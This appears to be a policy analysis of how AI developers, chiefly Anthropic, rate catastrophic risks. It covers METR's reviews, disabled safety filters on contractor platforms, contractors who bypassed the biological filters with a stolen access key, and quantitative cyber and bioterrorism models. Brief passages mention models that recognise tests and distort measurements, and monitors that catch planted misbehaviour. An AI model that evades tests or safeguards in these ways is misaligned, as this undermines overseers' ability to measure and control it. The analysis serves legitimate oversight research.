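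METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk. If anyone had misread the question and ticked "unlikely", nobody would have found out. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

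METR also questioned the step from the survey to the rating. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR objected that progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for every other field without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to justify it.

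### From "under 50%" to "very low"

METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. So the rating was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this in February, and some of the best evidence for it did not exist until the model had been in public use for months.

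Anthropic would have exposed the gap by publishing either a number or a reason. The only number it could have drawn from its survey was "below 50%", and readers who saw that next to "very low" would have asked how the company got from one to the other.

Anthropic could reasonably have argued that a model able to replace one junior employee is still far from causing a catastrophe, but that argument needs its own probability estimate. If a model that passed the survey's threshold had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a survey answer of "under 50%" would be compatible with a total risk of up to 5%. METR suggested adding the answer "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, which would have lowered the upper limit to 0.1%. It also suggested letting staff write in any percentage.

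With 16 percentages, reviewers could have seen whether the staff agreed and later compared their forecasts with events. But better answer options would not have made the staff good forecasters. METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how difficult this is.

Anthropic's report contained a possible reason for not giving a number. It said that the probabilities were "difficult to assess" and that staff had no "consensus on a specific likelihood". The first statement is boilerplate, but the second is more informative because it implies that staff held different views, and Anthropic could have published the range. Readers would have learned far more from a range of, say, 0.1% to 10% than from "very low".

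### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". It is hard to tell whether this was an increase, because Anthropic used both "low" and "very low" for this risk within four pages of its February report. The overall rating in February was "very low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, describes the rating as staying at "low".

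According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, however, the company had less confidence in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. It also reported signs that automated research was accelerating.

The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative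 than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it showed the uncertainty no better than a verbal rating would have. A rule that accepted a number without a range would have allowed it. A range such as "1.5 to 2.3" (an invented example) would have shown readers that the true figure could be above or below two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed by November (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential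 RSI in 2027*).

Both of METR's conclusions can be true, because the threshold concerns the speed of research and the rating concerns the chance of catastrophe. However, a company that has passed its own warning point should explain to readers why the risk is still low, rather than only give the rating.

Since February, Anthropic had also redefined its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web, it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but anyone comparing the two reports has to separate changes in the models from changes in the definition.

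### How METR quantified the speed-up

With its review, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was making its models better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

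Part of the estimate came from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, and labelled this a subjective estimate.

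This estimate is a good model for quantifying something uncertain, because METR published the disagreements and assumptions as well as the result. The one-sentence description of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves those out and gives only "around twice as quickly". The estimate concerns the speed of progress. For the risk of catastrophe, METR used the word "low" rather than a number, as Anthropic did.

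The study gives another reason for caution about staff surveys. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls asked about personal productivity, so the answers don't contradict a doubling in the pace of model improvement, but they show how far such impressions can be from that pace, which is what matters for risk.

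### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons failed for a different reason. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of individuals or small groups with limited resources using AI to obtain such weapons as "very low but not negligible".

Test results for the models were only modestly reassuring. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. But the ratio of the two scores, 2.5, was close to the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protections, and the trial did not include Opus 4.6, a more capable model.

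Anthropic gave fairly specific reasons why it could not turn such results into a level of risk. It did not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and it had to test models on safer stand-ins for the real tasks. These reasons come closer to a proper explanation for a missing number than anything in the report's discussion of automated research.

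The rating therefore depended heavily on safeguards, especially blocking classifiers. These filters read users' prompts and the model's output, and stop dangerous answers. In August Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and assess their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had used these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached Anthropic's review systems.

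Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the limited attackers this rating covered. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses).

Anthropic then used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

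This is reasonable evidence that nobody misused the platforms on a large scale. It is weakest for the red-teamers, whom Anthropic had named as a likely route for misuse. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, and ten of the 378 were malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even a reader who saw a malicious transcript might not have recognised it, since asking for dangerous information was part of a red-teamer's job.

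Anthropic now says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed the rating for that period to "low". It also thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed. In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

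### Would a number have been any better?

A numerical probability would probably have been just as wrong as the verbal rating, because Anthropic would have based it on the belief that the filters covered everyone it had not deliberately exempted. A figure such as 0.1% might even have made the mistake harder to suspect, because it would have looked carefully checked.

Numbers for the individual safeguards are more useful here, and the February report contained some. Anthropic reported that a life sciences company had up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, that "a few hundred" other users had them, and that a version for people with US security clearances did not require the filters. Excluding the government version, fewer than 11,000 people were exempt. Including the contractors, the total was about 60,000, nearly six times as many.

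The risk did not necessarily rise sixfold. Most contractors' conversations were short, which would have limited the risk, but the vendors' vetting was worse than Anthropic's, which would have raised it. Still, the comparison gives readers some idea of the size of the error, which they could barely infer from the change in rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

The written account was therefore valuable even though it was wrong, because it made a specific claim that later facts could contradict. But Anthropic lacked a check on whether the claim was true. It paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for a technique that reliably defeated the filters, and more than a hundred took part each month. However, the hackers worked through an access route that Anthropic had set up for them, so they could show how strong the filters were on that route but not whether the filters were running everywhere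 else.

An outside reviewer might have asked about that, but METR had reviewed only the sections on sabotage and automated research, and said it lacked expertise in chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the company's board, can ask for an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

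### What METR could see and publish

METR worked under different terms in each of its three most recent reviews. The table includes the October review of the misalignment argument for comparison.

| | May: automated research | October: misalignment | November: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | Yes | METR had sole control of its conclusions |
| Could Anthropic redact? | Yes, but it made no redactions | Yes, but it made no redactions | Yes, and it redacted most of the key evidence in the accompanying study |
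| Non-public evidence | A supplement with the survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report, internal metrics, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews |

The May review led to two corrections. METR expected Anthropic to state that one employee had never directly answered the survey question, and to describe the hypothetical improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the questionnaire had. METR published one review of the original report and another that assumed these changes, and recommended the first. The second mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix, where readers could easily miss it.

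Neither correction changed the rating. The review also came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and METR's conclusions did not apply to it.

By November METR had much better access but could publish much less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

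Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a developer that shared its research methods with rivals might well increase the danger. But the public again had to accept a conclusion largely on trust, as it did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's secret estimate of how much radiation an attack on Diablo Canyon would release. METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Still, a critic with the relevant expertise saw the withheld material in this case, whereas no outsider saw the Diablo Canyon figures.

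Other arrangements give the company more control. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR was not paid for this. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with one employee, so an error in Anthropic's records could easily have carried into the evaluation.

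### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. METR had said in its May review that it wanted to remove the veto. The November study suggests that the power to redact now matters more, since Anthropic can leave a conclusion intact but remove the evidence others would need to check it.

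People with that kind of access could in principle have found the missing filters by asking for a list of every route to a model and sending a forbidden test question through each one. But they would have needed to look at the contractors' platforms, which Anthropic's own staff had overlooked.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio has the expertise that METR lacks. But it also advised Anthropic on its chemical and biological threat models and helped develop some of the tests behind the February rating, so it may sometimes have to judge its own work.

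The partnership with Accenture raises a question about the evaluator's financial independence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic's own criteria for independence say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

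*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Better funding rules would address only the doubts about independence, because an evaluator with no financial ties to Anthropic would still have had to decide how to interpret 15 answers of "under 50%".

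## Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Readers can compare a company's claim that it cannot quantify a risk with outside attempts to quantify it. Independent researchers have published loss estimates for AI-assisted cyberattacks and annual probabilities for AI-assisted bioterrorism. These figures are rough and depend heavily on expert judgement. In the clearest check of such judgement so far, the median forecast was about five times too high. For automated research and misalignment, there appears to be no comparable model that covers every step from an AI system to a catastrophe.

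### How a cyber risk model works

The most detailed models come from SaferAI, whose staff also made much of the general case for numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year, first without AI and then with it:

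annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They built each model in six steps. The example here is ransomware, the only scenario for which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

1. **Choose a scenario.** About ten criminals with roughly $1 million break into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. They copy its data, encrypt the originals and demand about $100,000.
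2. **Divide the attack into steps.** The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. The criminals must succeed at every step in the model, so the team multiplied the steps' probabilities together, each on the assumption that the previous step had worked.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The team took figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed them.
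4. **Choose tests of AI ability.** One was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The other was BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.
5. **Ask experts what a test result would change.** A typical question was how likely the criminals would be to complete a certain step if their AI could solve a certain puzzle. Nine experts each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then answered again. The ransomware model alone required about 50 such estimates from each expert.
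6. **Simulate.** A computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of annual losses.

Small changes compound in a model like this. Suppose 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30%, the total becomes about $143 million. Disagreements between experts also compound, as they did between the two readings of Anthropic's ratings.

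### What the cyber models found

With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. With AI that could solve every task in both tests, the estimates were significantly higher still. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the higher estimates are probably closer to the present situation.

For eight of the nine models, however, Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effect by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where they could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the overall increase in risk could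 be more than ten times as large as Claude's.

AI seemed to reduce the damage in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled hackers. But the reduction was partly an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The results alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that AI protects governments from espionage.

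The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap widened as the AI in the question became more capable. Their total for ransomware was so skewed that the average was above the middle half of the simulated results. Some experts appropriately gave wide ranges when their best guess was far from the group's, but others hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

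Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the models can help defenders set priorities. The models also assume that criminals can get around an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their own. A developer that wanted to use the result in its own report would therefore need to add a factor for how often its safeguards fail, which it is better placed to estimate than SaferAI.

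### A probability for bioterrorism

Bioterrorism is very rare, so modellers have less data to start from than they do for cybercrime, which happens every day. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six inputs: how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

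| | Chance of an epidemic per year (90% range) | Expected deaths per year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capabilities | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| With them, and no new safeguards | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The second row assumes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The overlap between the two rows' ranges casts little doubt on the increase, because both rows depend on many of the same uncertain inputs. The least certain input is probably the share of people who would try. Righetti estimated that about three in ten million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would do so each year, a figure that no experiment could check.

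Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. Their agreement with the report is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because reviewers who have seen an author's figures tend to stay close to them. Murray and colleagues worry about the same bias in the reviews of their own baseline figures.

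### What a laboratory trial can measure

Researchers can test one of Righetti's six inputs, the share of people who could make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for eight weeks. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they tried to make is not known to cause disease. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

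Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. For example, 69% of the AI group grew human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

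Even a trial of this size leaves the effect of AI very uncertain. For the three core tasks, the results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The upper figure would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which is roughly the ten-point rise counted as dangerous in Righetti's model.

The trial also measured only help with laboratory tasks, not the probability of an attack. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, nobody tried to stop the participants, and none of them had to release anything. Most were undergraduates, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. A developer that cited the trial to justify rating biological risk "low" would have evidence about only one of the six inputs.

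### Forecasts checked against a result

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of them expected far more success than the trial found.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
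|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The virologists did worst despite knowing the most about the work, but the groups were too small to show whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field.

In an earlier survey, experts had erred in the other direction. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. Most of the experts expected those abilities between 2030 and 2040. But one of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*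 reports that OpenAI's o3 model could already do that. Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. These errors might partly cancel in a combined estimate, and nobody could tell from the total whether they had.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The results had surprised most of them, but a small change makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. The spread narrowed considerably, though by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

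### What the modellers dispute

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out the field's unsettled questions. People behind both of the leading approaches helped write it, so its criticisms come from within the field.

SaferAI follows particular attacks and estimates the losses. Jackson, Raman and others instead estimate how likely it is that a risk has crossed a limit at which a regulator should act. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. SaferAI uses such networks too, but the one by Jackson and colleagues covers the wider system, including defences, which makes it more complex. A variable with five yes-or-no inputs needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as defenders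 reacting to attackers who then change their methods.

The experts disagreed most clearly about how detailed a risk model should be. A more detailed model can capture more of how an attack works, but each added part needs an estimate, and many participants doubted that the available data justified the extra complexity. They also disagreed about whether AI could substitute for human experts. AI is cheap and fast, but a language model that estimates the danger of language models may share their blind spots, or may eventually have incentives to distort its answers. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, though they generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update regardless of the schedule.

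There was more agreement that the field needs several competing models, and concern that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds because they cover only the scenarios modeled. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit.

The workshop did not resolve how to check a model that predicts unprecedented disasters. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources differ so much on the damage that it is difficult to compare a model's predictions with past losses. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against trials and testing whether its conclusions hold when the doubtful inputs are changed.

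### Opinion in numerical form

One fair objection is that these figures are opinions in numerical form. SaferAI approached 43 experts for its ransomware model, and the nine who accepted supplied every estimate of what AI would change. Combining their guesses correctly in a simulation did not make the guesses better informed.

Modellers largely concede this and defend the numbers on other grounds. Murray and colleagues argue that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can produce very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most helpful. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI paper, points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. The nuclear comparison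 is the weakest of these arguments, because nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail.

The argument about finding disagreements is much stronger, and the novice trial supports it. The 27% forecast was an opinion, but it was precise enough for the trial to show it was wrong. This works only for testable inputs, though, and no trial will show whether the chance of an outbreak is 0.005% or 1%.

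Even a very wide range can be enough to make a decision. The hypothetical $200 million safeguard in the discussion of break-even analysis was worth its cost at any probability above 0.04% a year, and Righetti's entire range with AI is above that. A company that withholds a range because it is wide may therefore be withholding useful information.

### Asking insurers

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his colleagues Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose a programme for AI catastrophes similar to the US terrorism insurance programme. Each year the US Treasury invents an attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in the terrorism programme to report what it would cost them. The paper describes the 2026 exercise, in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware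 disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

The Treasury gives insurers the place, the target and the duration, and they work out the property damage, lost business and injury claims. A developer could use the same method to estimate the damage from a week without water in one region. But insurers count only insured losses, so the method would miss much of the harm from a pandemic that killed uninsured people.

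The Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that insurance underwriters assign both probabilities and losses to scenarios written by a separate team. Separating the two groups is sensible, because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it likely. Repeating the exercise would also reveal some disasters that nobody had thought of. But the underwriters would have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from, so their probabilities would still be expert opinion. And unlike in their usual work, they would lose no money if they misjudged an invented attack.

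Insurers already find ordinary AI losses hard to price. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on an independent rating of its safety practices. The bonds would produce a public price for the risk, but differences in what developers paid would come largely from the rating, which is a judgement.

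### Which risks can support a number

The table ranks four risks by how far measurement can take an analyst towards the probability and size of a catastrophe.

| Risk | What analysts can measure or have estimated | What remains mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyberattack | Past attacks and losses, AI test scores, annual damage in nine scenarios | How AI changes the number of attackers and the damage they do; new kinds of attack |
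| 2. Biological misuse | Help to novices in a laboratory; several estimates of annual probability | How many people would try, and whether an attack would spread |
| 3. Automated research | How much faster AI models are improving | Whether faster progress leads to catastrophe |
| 4. Misalignment | Misbehaviour in tests and known incidents | Whether models hide worse aims, and what they would do |

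Developers can no longer fairly claim that the risk from common cybercrimes cannot be quantified, because they could start from SaferAI's models and add what they know about their own safeguards. The risk of a first successful attack of a new kind, such as one that shuts down a national power grid for weeks, is harder to quantify. A developer could still estimate the damage, and could fairly decline to give a probability if it explained which steps it had no data for.

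Biological misuse comes second because every step in the risk chain has an estimate, but several of the estimates are weak. Righetti and the forecasters have published probabilities, so a developer can't fairly claim that producing one is impossible. It could reasonably argue that a 200-fold spread among experts is too wide to guide its decision, as long as it published the spread.

Analysts can measure automated research better than almost anything in biology, as METR did at Anthropic, but it ranks lower because what they measure is so far removed from the harm. A developer has no good reason, except perhaps secrecy, to leave out the speed of its research, but it has a fair reason not to convert that speed into a probability of disaster.

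The numbers are weakest for misalignment, because a model that recognises tests can distort the measurements. A company could still ask experts for probabilities, but Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on. "Cannot be quantified" is therefore often a fair explanation for the overall risk, but not for the parts that staff can count, such as how often a monitor catches misbehaviour they have planted.

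## What the cases share and where they differ

Organisations in all these cases found it easy to give a reason for not complying, but they seldom gave a good one. The cases differ mainly in who could do something about a bad one. No single reader had all four of these: the power to reject a bad reason, the expertise to recognise it, access to the evidence, and independence from the organisation that wrote it.

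| Regime | What it requires an organisation to explain | Adequate explanation | Who reads it | Who can reject it | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK governance code | Any departure from a provision | No binding standard; five criteria, now a checklist | Shareholders and their advisers; the FRC samples 100 reports a year | Shareholders, by voting or selling | 5% to 50% good, depending on the standard |
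| US environmental rule, 1986–2025 | Missing information about a serious harm | Four statements, including the agency's own evaluation | Other agencies, the public, opponents | Courts, though they cannot forbid a harmful project | In an audit of older statements, over a quarter of the forecasts checked were too vague to test |
| US cost-benefit guidance | Any important effect without a number | The "key reason(s)" and a description in words | The White House budget office (OMB), interest groups | OMB, and sometimes courts | The EPA gave a reason in 44 of 45 analyses, often a generic one |
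| EU Code of Practice | Why a risk is acceptable, but not why a number is missing | A detailed justification, including what would make it fail | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | The AI Office | Too new to judge |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The overall risk, and redactions | Whatever Anthropic considers sufficient | The public, METR | Nobody, though METR can disagree publicly | METR accepted the ratings it reviewed but found weak support for several claims |

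### Better analysis or only better documents

Analysis improved most clearly when organisations did new work rather than explaining why they hadn't. The owner of the Limerick plant changed the plant's design after modelling accidents, and Anthropic revised its list of threats while drafting its pilot report. The closest example of explanations leading to improvement is at the SEC, which told its staff to quantify or explain after it lost in court, but that changed a procedure and may not have changed any estimates. So the written account of every risk, which is the first half of the two-part rule, would probably improve rigour more than the second half.

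The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that British companies' reports still too often covered a board's discussions and decisions but not their effects.

The FRC's 2021 guidance is the closest thing to an experiment on whether detailed criteria help. Companies did become more candid about departing from the code. In a sample of 100, 58 claimed full compliance in 2020, 36 in 2021 and 27 in 2022, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2022). The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) found that, among companies that had not yet brought executives' pensions into line with the workforce's, the share that admitted this rose from 16% to 43% in a year. But companies' explanations hardly improved. The FRC had also complained publicly about hidden departures, which may explain the new candour better than the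 criteria do.

Even an explanation that meets most of the criteria can be unconvincing. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives a "more robust" example from a board that was due an outside evaluation in 2021. The board postponed it each year because its membership kept changing, ran internal surveys instead, and promised to choose a method for 2025. The explanation is specific and gives dates, but it describes four years of postponement. Readers can at least see how long the delay has lasted and ask when the reason for it will stop applying, which they could not do with an explanation such as "the science does not yet permit a reliable figure".

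### Five ways around the duty

A company that wanted to evade the two-part rule could use any of the methods in the table below. Not everyone who used them meant to evade anything, and some had good reasons for secrecy.

| Method | Where it happened | Would the two-part rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a risk off the list | Cohere dropped autonomous models from its framework; the Utah railway's regulator left out the oil drilling | No |
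| Stock reasons | The EPA cited "methodology and data limitations" | Only if someone can reject them |
| Ratings too vague to be wrong | Anthropic rated risks "low"; a housing statement promised "sufficient capacity" in schools | Mostly, because a rating alone would satisfy neither half |
| Numbers chosen to pass | xAI allowed dishonesty in up to half of test cases; the EPA removed most of the wetlands benefits from its total | No, and it might encourage them |
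| Withheld evidence | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hid its estimate of escaping radiation; Anthropic redacted METR's evidence | No |

Omissions are easiest to catch when someone other than the company decides what it must report on. In 2021 the FRC found undeclared departures from at least ten provisions. It could do this because every company is subject to the same code. An AI regulator could make the same check for the four risks that the EU Code names, but not for a risk that only the company knows about.

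The two-part rule could make invented numbers more common, because a company that publishes a number no longer has to explain why it has none. American factories report toxic releases by weight, and *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) points out that a factory can report fewer tons without making anyone safer. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes a related problem, that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may take actions that increase the risks they don't report, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. An AI company that published a figure for cyber fraud and a paragraph about loss of control might likewise put its effort into the figure.

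Withheld evidence does less damage if someone who has seen it can say whether it matters. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to METR and to an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement shows readers how far they can rely on the published evidence without revealing any secrets. METR could not make the same statement about its November study of Anthropic, where most of the best evidence was missing.

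### Power, expertise and access

Shareholders can remove the directors who wrote a poor explanation, but they see only what the company publishes and have seldom used their votes this way. The FRC reads explanations more closely than shareholders do but has less power to act on them. In 2021 it expected a new regulator, ARGA, to take over its work and have more powers against companies that gave no effective explanation. Five years later, the FRC still publishes its reviews under its own name.

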